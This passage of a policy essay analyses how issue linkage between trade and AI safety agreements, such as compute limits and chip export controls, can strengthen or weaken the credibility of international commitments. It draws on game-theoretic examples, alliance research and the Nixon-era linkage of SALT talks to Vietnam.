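# Issue linkage and the credibility of international AI safety commitments

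## What issue linkage is and which AI commitments it can affect

In November 2025 the United States suspended an export-control rule for one year as part of a deal with China that also covered rare earths, soybeans and tariffs, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). A year later both governments extended parts of the truce by two months. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security kept its rule suspended until January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026), and China extended the suspension of some of its own controls (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026).

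Such bargains are examples of issue linkage, which means making the terms or survival of an agreement on one issue depend on another issue. Soybeans have no bearing on who may buy American technology until negotiators connect the two. *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast, 2013) uses a narrower definition, "the simultaneous discussion of two or more issues for joint settlement", which excludes links that a government makes after an agreement is in force. The wider definition matters for AI because a government might sign an agreement on AI alone and find two years later that its partner has tied the agreement to a dispute over tariffs or territory.

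Governments link issues because it can produce deals that would otherwise fail. Conconi (2018) explains in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, a survey of the economic research, that two countries can cooperate by trading concessions across issues even where no single issue offers both of them a gain. Cash payments could in principle achieve the same result, but governments rarely pay each other to change policy. Governments can also have a less benign motive. Tollison and Willett (1979) observed in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* that most well-publicised proposals for linkage seemed to come from countries trying to use their bargaining power on one issue to influence others. Each added issue also makes a negotiation slower and harder, which helps explain why most agreements still deal with one subject at a time.

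### Forms of linkage, and credibility

Conconi follows the economist Giovanni Maggi in dividing linkage into three types. Negotiation linkage means settling several issues in one bargain. For example, two neighbours might settle disputes over an overgrown hedge and a parking space together, each giving way on one. Enforcement linkage means punishing a breach on one issue by withdrawing cooperation on another. If one neighbour lets the hedge grow back, the other stops sharing the parking space. Participation linkage means using benefits or penalties on one issue to bring others into an agreement on a different one, as when a block of flats opens its laundry room only to households that pay into the roof fund.

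Real policies often combine these forms of linkage. The European Union gives developing countries lower tariffs and can withdraw them from a country that violates the international conventions on forced labour, which works as enforcement linkage. A second tier of the same scheme works as participation linkage, because it offers further tariff cuts to vulnerable countries that ratify a set of conventions on human rights, labour and the environment and accept monitoring. The November 2025 exchange between the United States and China was negotiation linkage, and it would become enforcement linkage if the United States reinstated its rule because China had stopped shipping rare earths.

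The credibility of a commitment is the degree to which others have reason to expect a state to keep it. A tenant who leaves a deposit of two months' rent makes a more credible promise to look after the flat than an equally sincere tenant who leaves nothing. Other governments can judge what a state would lose by breaking a commitment, even though they cannot observe its sincerity.

A restriction is tradeable if the government holding it can relax it in return for an unrelated concession. Some tradeable restrictions are bargaining chips, which the government adopted or kept mainly to trade away. Others address a real concern, and the government would prefer to keep them. Foreign governments may be unable to tell the two kinds apart until someone offers a concession.

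### Why states cannot leave enforcement to a court

Inside a country, the injured party to a broken contract can sue, and the state will seize the defendant's property if necessary. No authority enforces agreements between states this way. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between governments, comes closest, but it can hear a dispute only when every state in the case has consented. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025), states can consent through a general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, a clause in a treaty, or a special agreement about one dispute. The United States gave its general acceptance in 1946 and withdrew it in 1985. Negotiators of an AI treaty could get around this by including a clause that gives the court jurisdiction.

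Making a state obey the judgment is much harder. The winning side can ask the UN Security Council for help, but the Council has never acted to enforce a judgment of the court, as Garay, Hathaway and Zhang point out in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (2025). They think the veto of the five permanent members is probably an important reason. China and the United States, the two countries that an agreement on AI would most need, both hold that veto. The United States ignored the court's ruling in favour of Nicaragua, then in 1986 vetoed two resolutions that reminded members of their duty to comply (The Intercept, 2024). In March 2022 the court ordered Russia, by thirteen votes to two, to suspend its military operations in Ukraine immediately (International Court of Justice, *The Court indicates provisional measures*, 2022), but Russia continued them.

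Garay and colleagues find that compliance with the court's judgments remains strong overall, even though states have largely ignored its interim orders in several recent conflicts. Since nobody compels them, states that comply must have their own reasons. The remedy that Garay and colleagues propose also relies on states. They argue that the duty to obey the court is owed to every country, so any country could respond to defiance with countermeasures. Countermeasures on a different issue would be enforcement linkage. A stronger outside enforcer might also have drawbacks. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cite some evidence from private contracts that coercive sanctions can crowd out the parties' own efforts to keep a bargain, and they explore whether the same happens between states.

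An agreement between states therefore has to enforce itself. As Conconi summarizes the research, cooperation lasts when the threat of long-run punishment outweighs the short-run gain from cheating. Suppose two governments agree to cap the size of the computer systems on which their companies train AI, and one of them could gain a year's lead by secretly exceeding the cap. It will hold back if it expects the other side to find out and expects the consequences to outweigh the benefit of the lead. States cannot punish a breach they do not detect, so verification, the means by which parties check that others are complying, is part of what makes a commitment credible.

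Linkage can alter both sides of that comparison. If a breach would also end a valuable trade arrangement, a government has more to lose by cheating. But linkage can also give a government a reason to cheat. One that would never abandon a limit to gain a technical lead might do so to end crippling tariffs.

### Compute and the case for limiting it

Many proposals for international AI agreements concern compute, meaning the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the processing those chips do. Training an advanced model takes a large number of these chips working together, so limiting the chips is a way to limit a model before anyone builds it.

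Compute is attractive for practical reasons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it as a stand-in for AI capability that is detectable, excludable and quantifiable in ways that training data and the capabilities themselves are not. Excludable means that a supplier or a government can deny someone access. A handful of firms control chip design, fabrication and the critical manufacturing equipment, according to the summary of earlier research in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that inspectors who could account for nearly all AI chips, and confirm that the chips were doing something harmless, could be confident that no dangerous project was under way in secret. It also cautions that the types of hardware useful for AI may change.

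The most direct use of this lever is the worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Authorities would track chips, components and users through the supply chain and restrict access to computing resources to prevent the training of dangerously powerful systems. It is uncertain how long this would work. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a model in which large developers hold a big advantage over others only for a time, and it calls this period a possible "governance window". If that is right, a limit on large computing projects would do less for safety as smaller projects caught up, and governments would have less reason to keep it.

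Governments can count compute and withhold it, which makes it just as useful for putting pressure on another country as for preventing dangerous training runs. A limit on compute can therefore attract both people who worry about safety and people who want leverage. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* makes the related point that states and companies have a hold over compute because it is concentrated and others can be excluded from using it, and that these same features make it hard to share as a common resource.

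### Three kinds of AI restriction

Public debate tends to use "AI controls" for measures that differ in whom they bind and who can lift them.

Controls on a rival's access are the most familiar. They are usually export controls, national rules that forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad or require a licence to do so. The rule that Washington suspended in 2025 is one example. It automatically extended existing restrictions to any company at least half-owned by organisations on the Entity List, the American list of foreign bodies that face special licence requirements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). That rule did not single out AI, but a newer one covers AI hardware. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide significant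 computing power to companies with headquarters in China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States tightened this control in the same month that it prolonged the suspension of the other. Export controls are easy to trade in negotiations because a government that imposed one alone can lift it without other countries' agreement.

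A state needs no foreign partner to set domestic AI safety rules, such as requiring companies to test their models or report accidents. These rules bind domestic companies, or every company selling in the domestic market. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill that *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) calls pathbreaking, but the governor vetoed it. Foreign governments may still ask a state to remove such rules as a condition of a trade deal. Some of the companies under the rules may privately hope the request succeeds, so foreign and domestic pressure can push for the same result.

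Mutual limits are restrictions that two or more states each accept on condition that the others do. A compute agreement, in which states agree to limit, report or inspect the compute used for AI, would be a mutual limit. The pause button of Al Ramiah and colleagues is a proposal for such an agreement. A party to a mutual limit cannot give up its restraint in exchange for something from an outsider without breaking its commitment to its partners. However, it can threaten to leave unless its partners make concessions on another issue, which puts the whole agreement at risk.

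Most of the available evidence on linkage and AI concerns export controls on chips, which serve military and commercial rivalry as well as safety. Winter-Levy, who interviewed officials, companies and researchers in several countries, describes these mixed motives. Some supporters of strict controls want to preserve an American lead in militarily useful technology, and some fear that if more countries join the race, everyone will have less room for testing and safeguards. Opponents warn that American firms will lose sales and that foreign customers will turn to Chinese suppliers. Another group, which includes promoters of international safety standards and diplomats seeking influence, would use access to American AI as a bargaining tool.

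This makes the history of chip controls only indirect evidence of whether governments would trade away a mutual safety agreement, though it reveals a good deal about how they bargain over compute. When Washington relaxes a control, an observer cannot easily tell whether it was weighing safety, military advantage or its chipmakers' lost sales. In the official notice of the 2025 suspension, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave no reason for the pause and said only that it would continue to evaluate national security and foreign policy interests. The incentives also differ. An export control is meant to hold a rival back, so the rival always has a motive to offer concessions for its removal, whereas a partner in a mutual limit agreed to that limit and presumably gains something from it.

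### The question

Making a restriction exchangeable for other things could weaken or strengthen it, perhaps depending on conditions. It could weaken the restriction because other governments that expect it to be traded away have less reason to plan around it and more reason to wait, and they may doubt that safety was ever its purpose. It could also strengthen the restriction through self-enforcement, because a state has more reason to keep its word if breaking it would mean losing trade as well as safety.

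Existing research on other subjects suggests that the effect of linkage depends on the conditions. In laboratory games that tied trade to a shared public good, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, found that linkage could help or hurt, depending on the relative size of the gains from trade and on whether players decided to link collectively or individually. The theoretical paper *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* similarly finds mixed effects, which depend on how the issues interact. Poast found that offers of trade cooperation made military alliances more credible between 1860 and 1945, and also made negotiators more likely to reach agreement. However, such offers had no positive effect in alliance negotiations from 1815 to 1859.

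## How linkage can strengthen or weaken a commitment

Linkage can help governments reach an agreement and keep it. As an example of the first, suppose country A wants country B to report its largest AI training runs, which would make A better off by 6 and B worse off by 2. B wants A to cut a tariff, which would make B better off by 7 and A worse off by 3. (These payoffs, and all payoffs and probabilities in the examples below, are illustrative and don't come from data.) Each government refuses the other's request when it is made separately. If they agree to both together, A has a net gain of 3 and B has a net gain of 5.

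Tollison and Willett used the economic theory of exchange to explain deals like this one, and the example works like barter because each side gives up something the other values more. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, analysed how adding or removing issues changes the zone of possible agreement, which is the range of settlements that every party prefers to no deal. Adding an issue can create or enlarge this zone, but it can also eliminate it. If B insisted on including fishing rights that would cost A another 4, A would lose 1 on the whole package and walk away. Removing the fishing rights would make the deal possible again.

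The order of the talks can also matter. Conconi describes a model by Brian Copeland in which countries that export pollution-intensive goods want a binding promise of free trade before anyone discusses pollution. Free trade commits them to polluting more if the environmental talks fail, so they enter those talks in a stronger position. A country that imports AI chips might similarly want a guaranteed supply before it discusses limits on using them.

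Sebenius also covers one-sided gains from the use of power, which Tollison and Willett saw as the motive behind most well-publicised linkage proposals. Suppose that, instead of offering a tariff cut, A threatens to impose a new tariff, which would cost B 5, unless B reports its training runs. B reports them because it loses only 2 by doing so, but it is worse off than before the threat. It will keep reporting only while it believes the threat, and it has a strong incentive to find other customers for its exports. Under the original exchange, B would have had an incentive to keep reporting so that it did not lose the tariff cut.

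Each side is still tempted to cheat on a deal that both welcomed. Once A has cut its tariff, B could take the gain of 7 and still hide its training runs.

### The condition for keeping a promise

Economists usually study this temptation with a repeated game, in which the same governments face the same choice period after period and each can respond to what the other did before. Cooperation lasts if

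d ≤ g · δ/(1−δ)

Here d is the one-time gain from cheating, g is what the cheater loses in every later period because the other side stops cooperating, and δ (delta) is the weight the government puts on the next period compared with the present one. If δ is 0.8 and a period is a year, a loss next year counts for 80% as much as the same loss today, a loss the year after counts for 64%, and so on. These weights add up to δ/(1−δ), which is 4 in this case. The government therefore compares d with four times the yearly loss g.

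Suppose a government would gain 10 at once by cheating on an AI limit and lose 2 a year afterwards. It values those future losses at 8 today, which is less than the gain, so it cheats. If it cheated on a trade agreement with the same partner, it would gain 8 and lose 4 a year, which it values at 16, so it keeps that agreement. Now suppose the two governments agree that a breach of either agreement will end both. A government planning to cheat might as well cheat on both at once, because it will lose both anyway. It would then gain 18 and lose 6 a year, which it values at 24, so it keeps both agreements, including the AI limit it would otherwise have broken.

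The AI limit holds because the trade agreement had spare enforcement power. This is the amount by which the future loss from breaking an agreement exceeds the immediate gain. The trade agreement had 8 to spare and the AI limit was 2 short, so the linked pair has 6 to spare. If the trade agreement had also been 2 short, linking them would have achieved nothing. Conconi traces this point to the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston, who studied companies that collude in several markets. When the issues are alike and do not affect each other, linkage raises the temptation to cheat and the punishment in the same proportion.

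*Linkage Politics* (Lohmann, 1997) extended the idea to promises a government makes to different audiences. A "credibility surplus" in domestic politics can offset a deficit abroad, or the other way round, if a breach at one level leads to a breakdown at the other. For example, AI companies might accept strict testing at home on the understanding that their foreign competitors face an equivalent limit. A government that broke the international limit would lose its companies' cooperation too. Lohmann also identified conditions under which governments do better to keep domestic and international issues separate.

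All of this assumes that the partner would carry out its threat. Ending a trade agreement hurts the country that ends it, so A might respond to an AI breach with a protest and go on trading. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, acknowledges that governments may not carry out such a threat. With the numbers above, however, B does not need to be certain of punishment to be deterred. If B cheats on the AI limit alone, it gains 10 and certainly loses the benefits of the limit, worth 8. A one-in-eight chance of also losing the trade agreement, worth 16, offsets the remaining gain of 2. Linkage with a valuable agreement can therefore deter cheating even when the threat is doubtful, provided the other side is likely to discover the breach.

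### How trouble on one issue spreads

Suppose now that the AI limit is worth more to the government, so that it would lose 3 a year instead of 2 if the limit ended. That loss counts for 12, more than the 10 it would gain by cheating, so the limit holds without linkage. The two governments link it to the trade agreement anyway. The government still has no reason to cheat on both, since it would gain 18 and lose 28.

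A few years later the trade agreement has lost most of its value, perhaps because the two countries have found other suppliers, and the government would lose only 1 a year by ending it. The combined loss is then 4 a year, which counts for 16 and no longer outweighs the gain of 18. The government breaks both agreements, although it would have kept the AI limit if the two had not been linked.

| Illustrative case (δ = 0.8) | Gain from cheating | Yearly loss afterwards | Weight of that loss | Result |
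|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI limit alone | 10 | 2 | 8 | Fails |
| Trade agreement alone | 8 | 4 | 16 | Holds |
| Weak AI limit linked to trade | 18 | 6 | 24 | Holds |
| Stronger AI limit alone | 10 | 3 | 12 | Holds |
| Stronger AI limit linked to trade that has lost its value | 18 | 4 | 16 | Fails |

The stronger AI limit can survive if the parties let the trade agreement collapse without treating that as the end of the limit, and trust each other to do the same. Neither side would then have a reason to abandon the limit, since it can hold without the trade agreement.

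The weak limit fails the test on its own, so it lasts only as long as the trade agreement supports it. The yearly value of trade can fall from 4 to 2.5 before the linked pair fails, which gives the limit some protection against ordinary trade disputes but not against a serious rupture. Governments considering linkage therefore need to know whether the limit could hold without it. If it could, linkage adds a new danger for little benefit. Otherwise, they may have to accept that danger to have a limit at all.

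An AI agreement with spare enforcement power can also support a weaker trade agreement. When trade's yearly value falls to 1.75, the trade agreement fails on its own because the gain from breaking it, 8, exceeds the loss, 7. It still survives if it is linked to the stronger AI limit, because the combined loss of 4.75 a year counts for 19. A safety agreement might therefore preserve a trade relationship that would otherwise break down, although few governments would sign one for that purpose.

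### When the issues affect each other

So far we have assumed that the gain from cheating on two issues is the sum of the gains from cheating on each. That assumption is reasonable for AI and soybeans, but less so for AI and the minerals used to make chips.

*Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo, 2001) models two countries that face any number of issues. Each issue is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Spagnolo finds that a single "grand international agreement" is best when the issues are separate and the countries are alike, because it lets governments move spare enforcement power to wherever they need it.

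Linkage strengthens a commitment even more if the issues are substitutes, meaning that a government values a gain on one less when it is already doing well on the other. For example, a government that needs one foreign-policy triumph before an election benefits less from a second. Cheating on both issues therefore brings less than the sum of the separate gains, and losing cooperation on both at once hurts more than the sum of the separate losses.

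If the issues are complements, a gain on one makes a gain on the other more valuable. Suppose a government secretly exceeds a limit on compute and also cuts off its rival's supply of rare earths. The shortage slows the rival's chip production, so the secret training run gives the government a longer lead. The stronger AI limit and the healthy trade agreement each hold alone, and breaking both would normally gain the government 18. But if the two breaches reinforce each other, the gain might be 30. The government would then break both, because the combined loss counts for only 28.

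Governments are tempted to break both agreements whether or not the agreements are linked, so linkage does not cause this problem. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, suggests that linkage reduces the available enforcement power when issues are complements. The 2001 version concludes, more carefully, that linkage can harm cooperation in this case if it prevents governments from using another remedy, delegation.

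Delegation here means giving each issue to a separate national agency. If one agency controls the compute limit and another controls mineral exports, and they cannot coordinate a breach, each faces only its own temptation. The AI agency compares 10 with 12 and the trade agency compares 8 with 16, so both keep their agreements. Delegation would fail if a leader could quickly overrule both agencies. In Spagnolo's model, a law requiring parliament to discuss and approve any change to the agencies' mandates is enough to make delegation credible. Linkage may do harm if it forces governments to put both issues back under one office, particularly when the two agreements have similar amounts of spare enforcement power and so gain little from sharing it. Spagnolo finds that combining delegation and linkage, where governments can do so, works better still, because delegation reduces the gain from cheating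 and linkage increases the punishment.

Limão is less optimistic about linking unrelated issues. The trade agreement in the first example had 8 units of unused enforcement power. In Limão's model there is none left over, because governments have already made tariffs as low as they can without tempting each other to cheat. If they want stricter environmental rules, they have to free some enforcement power by allowing higher tariffs. They end up with more cooperation on the environment and less on trade, or the reverse if environmental rules are easier to enforce.

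The same could happen with AI. Suppose the trade agreement is so ambitious that a country would gain 16 by cheating and lose 4 a year, which is just enough to deter it. Linking this agreement to the weak AI limit would fail, because the combined gain from cheating, 26, exceeds the combined loss of 24. The governments could instead choose a more modest trade agreement, in which cheating brings 12 and costs 3.8 a year. The combined gain would then be 22, less than the combined loss of 23.2, so both agreements would hold. Both countries would give up a little trade and get an AI limit. The governments may well consider that a good bargain, but the people who lose the trade may not. Limão points out that such losses can stop governments from adopting linkage even when a country gains overall.

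Linkage can, however, create new enforcement power in Limão's model if the two policies are complements. The policies in this case are a tariff and an environmental tax, and they are complements if raising the tariff makes it more worthwhile to raise the tax. Spagnolo's model gives this result for substitutes instead, but Spagnolo applies the term to the payoffs from the issues, not to the policies themselves.

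In Limão's model, a government cheats by raising its tariff and lowering its environmental tax. If a higher tariff makes a higher tax more attractive, a government that has already cheated on the tariff gains less by also cheating on the tax, much as with Spagnolo's substitutes. A negotiator can ignore the terminology and ask whether breaking one agreement would make it less worthwhile to break the other. If so, linkage can strengthen both. Limão finds that linkage can do this only if pollution crosses borders, governments care a good deal about it, and the industries that compete with imports have weak lobbies.

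By this test, minerals are riskier to link to a compute limit than soybeans. A country's threat to withhold minerals may be a stronger punishment, but withholding them would also let it gain more from its own cheating on compute.

Limão also proves that governments can sustain with linkage any pair of policies they can sustain without it. The proof compares the two arrangements under fixed conditions, with governments that choose the best package for those conditions. It is consistent with the example in which the AI limit failed when trade lost its value, because there the conditions changed after the governments had signed, and they did not redesign the package. Linkage is much safer for governments that can renegotiate quickly.

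### A restriction that is for sale

A restriction that a government is willing to trade away can end without anyone cheating. Suppose there is a 15% chance each year that another country offers enough to get it lifted. The restriction then has a 44% chance of lasting five years (0.85^5) and a 20% chance of lasting ten. At those odds, a foreign company may well put off redesigning its products around the restriction.

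Offers are more likely before a summit or during a trade dispute, so a restriction may be fairly safe for two years and then in great danger for two weeks. A steady rate is therefore a simplification, but it is useful for showing how quickly a modest yearly risk adds up.

The possibility that one party will trade away a mutual limit can weaken that limit before anyone makes an offer. Limão's δ combines a government's patience with the chance that the relationship continues for another period. If there is a 15% chance each year that one party will trade the limit away, a partner that gave next year's benefits a weight of 0.8 now gives them 0.8 × 0.85, or 0.68. The multiplier on yearly benefits falls from 4 to about 2.1. The stronger AI limit held when its future benefits were worth 12 against a gain of 10 from cheating. Those benefits are now worth only 6.4, so the partner cheats.

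Linkage to trade could make up the shortfall. If the trade agreement is secure, losing it still counts for 16, so the combined loss of 22.4 exceeds the combined gain of 18. Linkage therefore makes a limit more credible when it ties the limit to a secure trade agreement, but less credible when it allows the limit to be bargained away in a trade negotiation.

### What others learn from a sale

Governments say their restrictions serve safety or security, and foreign observers have to decide whether to believe them. Bargaining over several issues can help, according to Trager's model in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (2024). In the model, statements alone convey nothing when states negotiate over only one issue. With two or more, states can sometimes communicate which matters more to them. What a government agrees or refuses to give up is therefore evidence about its priorities.

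Suppose observers think there is a 70% chance that a restriction is sincere and a 30% chance that it is a bargaining chip. Suppose also that a government offered a good deal would have a 10% chance of trading away a sincere restriction and an 80% chance of trading away a bargaining chip. Out of 100 such restrictions, governments would trade away 7 of the 70 sincere ones and 24 of the 30 bargaining chips. Only 7 of the 31 restrictions traded away would be sincere, so an observer who sees a government trade one away should lower the probability that it was sincere from 70% to 23%.

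A refusal has the opposite effect, raising the probability of sincerity to 91%. A second refusal raises it to 98%. A government that wants others to believe its restriction is sincere may benefit from receiving tempting offers and publicly turning them down.

A restriction's age is also some evidence of its purpose, as long as other countries have been trying to buy it. If a serious offer comes every two years on average, a government would sell a sincere restriction with a probability of about 5% a year and a bargaining chip with a probability of about 40%. The average risk in the first year is 15.5%, close to the figure used earlier. But bargaining chips are sold off quickly, so the restrictions that remain are mostly sincere. The chance that a restriction survives five years is therefore 56% rather than 44%, and observers can be 96% confident that one that lasts that long is sincere.

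What the government gets in return also matters, since almost any government might relax a safety rule to prevent a war. If the offer is so good that a government would trade away even a sincere restriction with a probability of 0.4, the trade lowers the probability of sincerity only to 54%. Observers would have more reason to doubt a government that traded a restriction for a few shiploads of grain. They can also look at what the government asked for. If it gave up an export control in return for inspections of foreign data centres, it may have advanced the control's purpose.

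These inferences can spread to countries that took no part in the sale. Some of these countries may have been considering similar restrictions because they believed the seller's warnings about the risk. If they now think the warnings were a pretext, they have less reason to act. They may be mistaken, since even in the first example 7 of the 31 sales involve a government that meant what it said.

### Building leverage and inventing restrictions

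The 15% chance of a winning offer depends partly on whether governments think a restriction can be traded away. If they learn that it can, those that want it lifted will try to find something to offer or to threaten.

Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, provide evidence that countries behave this way. They find that when relations worsen and countries anticipate disputes, they adjust their trade to build up the power that comes from being able to disrupt another country's trade. They also find that increases in this power lead to more bilateral engagement and negotiation. Their results concern international trade in general rather than AI restrictions, but the incentive should be at least as strong for a country that has already seen a technology control relaxed in exchange for minerals or market access.

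If the buyer's preparations raise the chance of a winning offer by five percentage points each year, from 15% in the first year to 35% in the fifth, the restriction has a 23% chance of surviving five years, compared with 44% if the yearly chance stays at 15%. Some of the preparations will also outlast the sale. A country that gained control of a mineral supply to remove one restriction can use it against the next.

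The seller's incentives also change. Suppose a restriction costs a country's own companies 1 a year and has no safety value. If there is a 15% chance each year of selling it for 10, it brings in an average of 1.5 a year and is worth adopting. Conconi describes a related effect in a 2007 model by Limão, where a large country offers a small one lower tariffs in exchange for cooperation on issues such as labour standards. The large country can then gain by raising its tariffs on other countries, at their expense, because that makes its offer to the small country more valuable.

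When some governments invent restrictions to use as bargaining chips, a government that really is worried about AI accidents has to do more to convince others that its own restrictions are sincere. If invented restrictions become so common that observers start with a 40% belief in a restriction's sincerity instead of 70%, selling the restriction lowers that belief to 8%. Refusing to sell it raises the belief only to 75%, compared with 91% from the higher starting point.

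### Evidence from military alliances

These ideas are difficult to test on real treaties. A researcher who looks only at signed agreements cannot tell whether linkage helped to produce them, because the failed offers are missing. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) identifies this as the main obstacle. It examines European negotiations over military alliances, in which governments sometimes also offered trade cooperation. Trade and defence make a good test because governments can easily negotiate them separately, and often do, so a trade clause in an alliance treaty is likely to be a deliberate link.

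Poast combined an existing database of alliance treaties with new data on negotiations that had ended without a treaty. Poast used a statistical method called matching to compare negotiations in which somebody offered trade cooperation with otherwise similar negotiations in which nobody did. According to the abstract of the dissertation in which Poast first developed the research, an offer to add an economic dimension raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points in negotiations between 1860 and 1945.

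There are reasons to treat this large effect with caution. Matching can account only for differences that the researcher has measured. Governments may have offered trade mainly when they already sensed that a deal was close, which would make the offers look more effective than they were. Historical records may also leave out some offers made in failed negotiations, and this too would inflate the estimate.

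Poast found no positive effect for 1815 to 1859. The sample is small, but the result makes sense if governments then placed little value on trade concessions. In the repeated game, linking an alliance to something of little value adds almost nothing to g. An offer of trade in AI negotiations today would likewise have to be worth something to the government receiving it, and it may not be if that government is trying to become self-sufficient.

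Evidence on agricultural trade also suggests that linkage helps governments reach agreement. *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004) examines American negotiations with Japan and the European Union. It argues that linkage helps governments overcome domestic opposition to opening their farm markets by raising the stakes of the talks, and that institutions make linkage more effective by making it more credible. However, Davis inferred the degree of linkage from the institutional setting of each negotiation, whereas Poast recorded the offers themselves.

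Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, studied buffer states to find out whether linkage also makes states keep their promises after they sign a treaty. Buffer states lie between two rivals that are at war or have recently fought. They are prone to invasion, so other states are reluctant to promise them protection and may not keep the promise when war comes. Poast reasoned that if trade provisions make alliances more reliable even for buffer states, they should do so almost anywhere.

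Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were occupied and invaded at a lower rate than those in other alliances, and their allies committed fewer opportunistic violations of the treaties. Third parties also attacked these states less often, which is especially relevant to credibility because it suggests that outsiders believed the allies would keep their word. However, governments may have added trade provisions to the alliances they valued most and would have honoured anyway.

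Poast's view that linkage should work in nearly any context is harder to accept for an AI agreement between rivals. Buffer states are a hard case because they are in danger, but their allies usually don't want them to be weaker. Rivals who limit a technology do want each other to be weaker, and each gains from cheating partly because the other falls behind. This makes d larger in the repeated game, so a trade agreement would need more spare enforcement power to maintain the limit.

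Violations of AI safety commitments can also be harder to detect than violations of alliance commitments. Everyone can see when a country fails to defend an ally under attack, but a secret training run may go unnoticed for months.

The alliance studies also do not test what happens when a government can give up a restriction in exchange for something else. The governments that Poast studied added trade benefits to a security promise and stood to lose those benefits if they broke it. A government that trades away an AI restriction instead gains a benefit by giving it up.

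## SALT and the Jackson–Vanik amendment: arms and trade tied to Soviet conduct

During the 1970s, American leaders tied arms control and trade to Soviet conduct on other issues. Presidents did this through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which aimed to cap long-range nuclear missiles and bombers and produced agreements in 1972 and 1979. Congress did it through the Jackson–Vanik amendment, a 1975 law that withheld normal trade from communist countries that stopped their citizens from leaving. Unlike the allies in Poast's studies, the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals.

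### Arms talks as a reward for help in Vietnam

The Soviet Union tried linkage before Richard Nixon did. In the last two years of Lyndon Johnson's presidency, it delayed arms talks by tying them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East, according to a State Department history. By the time Nixon took office in January 1969, Moscow was asking for talks, and he hoped to get something in return. *Soviet Union, January 1969–October 1970*, a published collection of official American documents, includes his remark to the National Security Council that month: "Talking on the strategic arms issues is certainly the carrot."

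Nixon explained the policy in a letter to William Rogers, the secretary of state, on February 4. Johnson's administration had tried to keep conflicts elsewhere from affecting areas of common interest. Nixon thought this might be sound for cultural and scientific exchanges, but not for the largest issues. He feared that the Soviets would use arms talks as a "safety valve" while they made trouble elsewhere, and pointed out that disarmament talks had followed the Soviet invasion of Hungary within nine months. He said he did not want "artificial linkages" between particular points, but the start of arms talks would depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Paris negotiations on Vietnam. His administration would publicly keep open the possibility of no talks at all.

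Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador to Moscow, warned Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, that demanding political concessions first might have the opposite effect. A Soviet diplomat in Washington had already described one way this could happen. He said his government was so sensitive to "blackmail" that it reacted severely when the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, reported an earlier American attempt at linkage, and Dobrynin then stopped reporting such attempts.

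In April Kissinger read Dobrynin an offer. Nixon was willing to begin arms talks, consider summit meetings and discuss a broad relaxation of trade restrictions, but a Vietnam settlement was "the key to everything". An American envoy would meet a North Vietnamese negotiator, in Moscow if the Soviets wished, and the two would have about two months to agree. Dobrynin asked whether the United States would refuse to enter arms talks if the war continued. Kissinger did not confirm that link, replying that Washington would keep talking but might take measures that would create "a complicated situation".

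Dobrynin said that Moscow would pass the proposal to Hanoi but would never threaten to cut off Hanoi's supplies, because China was already accusing the Soviet Union of betraying a fellow communist state. Kissinger later recalled that Moscow never answered the proposal.

By June the United States had offered to open arms talks anyway and was withholding a summit instead. Kissinger (1969), in *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin June 11 1969*, recorded telling the ambassador that there was no prospect of a summit without a settlement in Vietnam. Dobrynin complained that the Americans always seemed to link things. In his own report to Moscow, he described Vietnam as Nixon's foremost foreign-policy problem and connected it with Nixon's hopes of re-election. By offering so much for help on Vietnam, the United States had shown the Soviets how badly Nixon needed that help.

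In October Dobrynin proposed opening the talks on November 17, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, and they began in Helsinki on that date. Linkage had helped delay arms control by most of a year, but the war continued and Nixon had not obtained a Vietnam settlement.

Moscow soon used the same method. In 1970 Nixon wanted a summit, partly to quieten protests over the invasion of Cambodia, and Dobrynin kept raising other subjects that Kissinger took to be Soviet conditions for a summit. "They were playing our game of 1969," Kissinger later wrote, in a passage quoted in the State Department's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985).

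Linkage worked better in 1971. Kissinger tied negotiations over Western access to West Berlin to progress on SALT, and tied SALT to a Soviet freeze on offensive missiles. In May the Soviets agreed to limit offensive and defensive missiles at the same time, although they had wanted to deal with defences first. An agreement on Berlin followed in September. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger lists both among the achievements of his private channel with Dobrynin. Moscow had far more control over its own missiles and the roads to Berlin than over Hanoi, so it could deliver what Washington asked for. It was also worried about China. Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, invited Nixon to Moscow in August 1971, a few weeks after Kissinger's secret visit to Beijing became public.

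### The mined harbour and the Moscow summit

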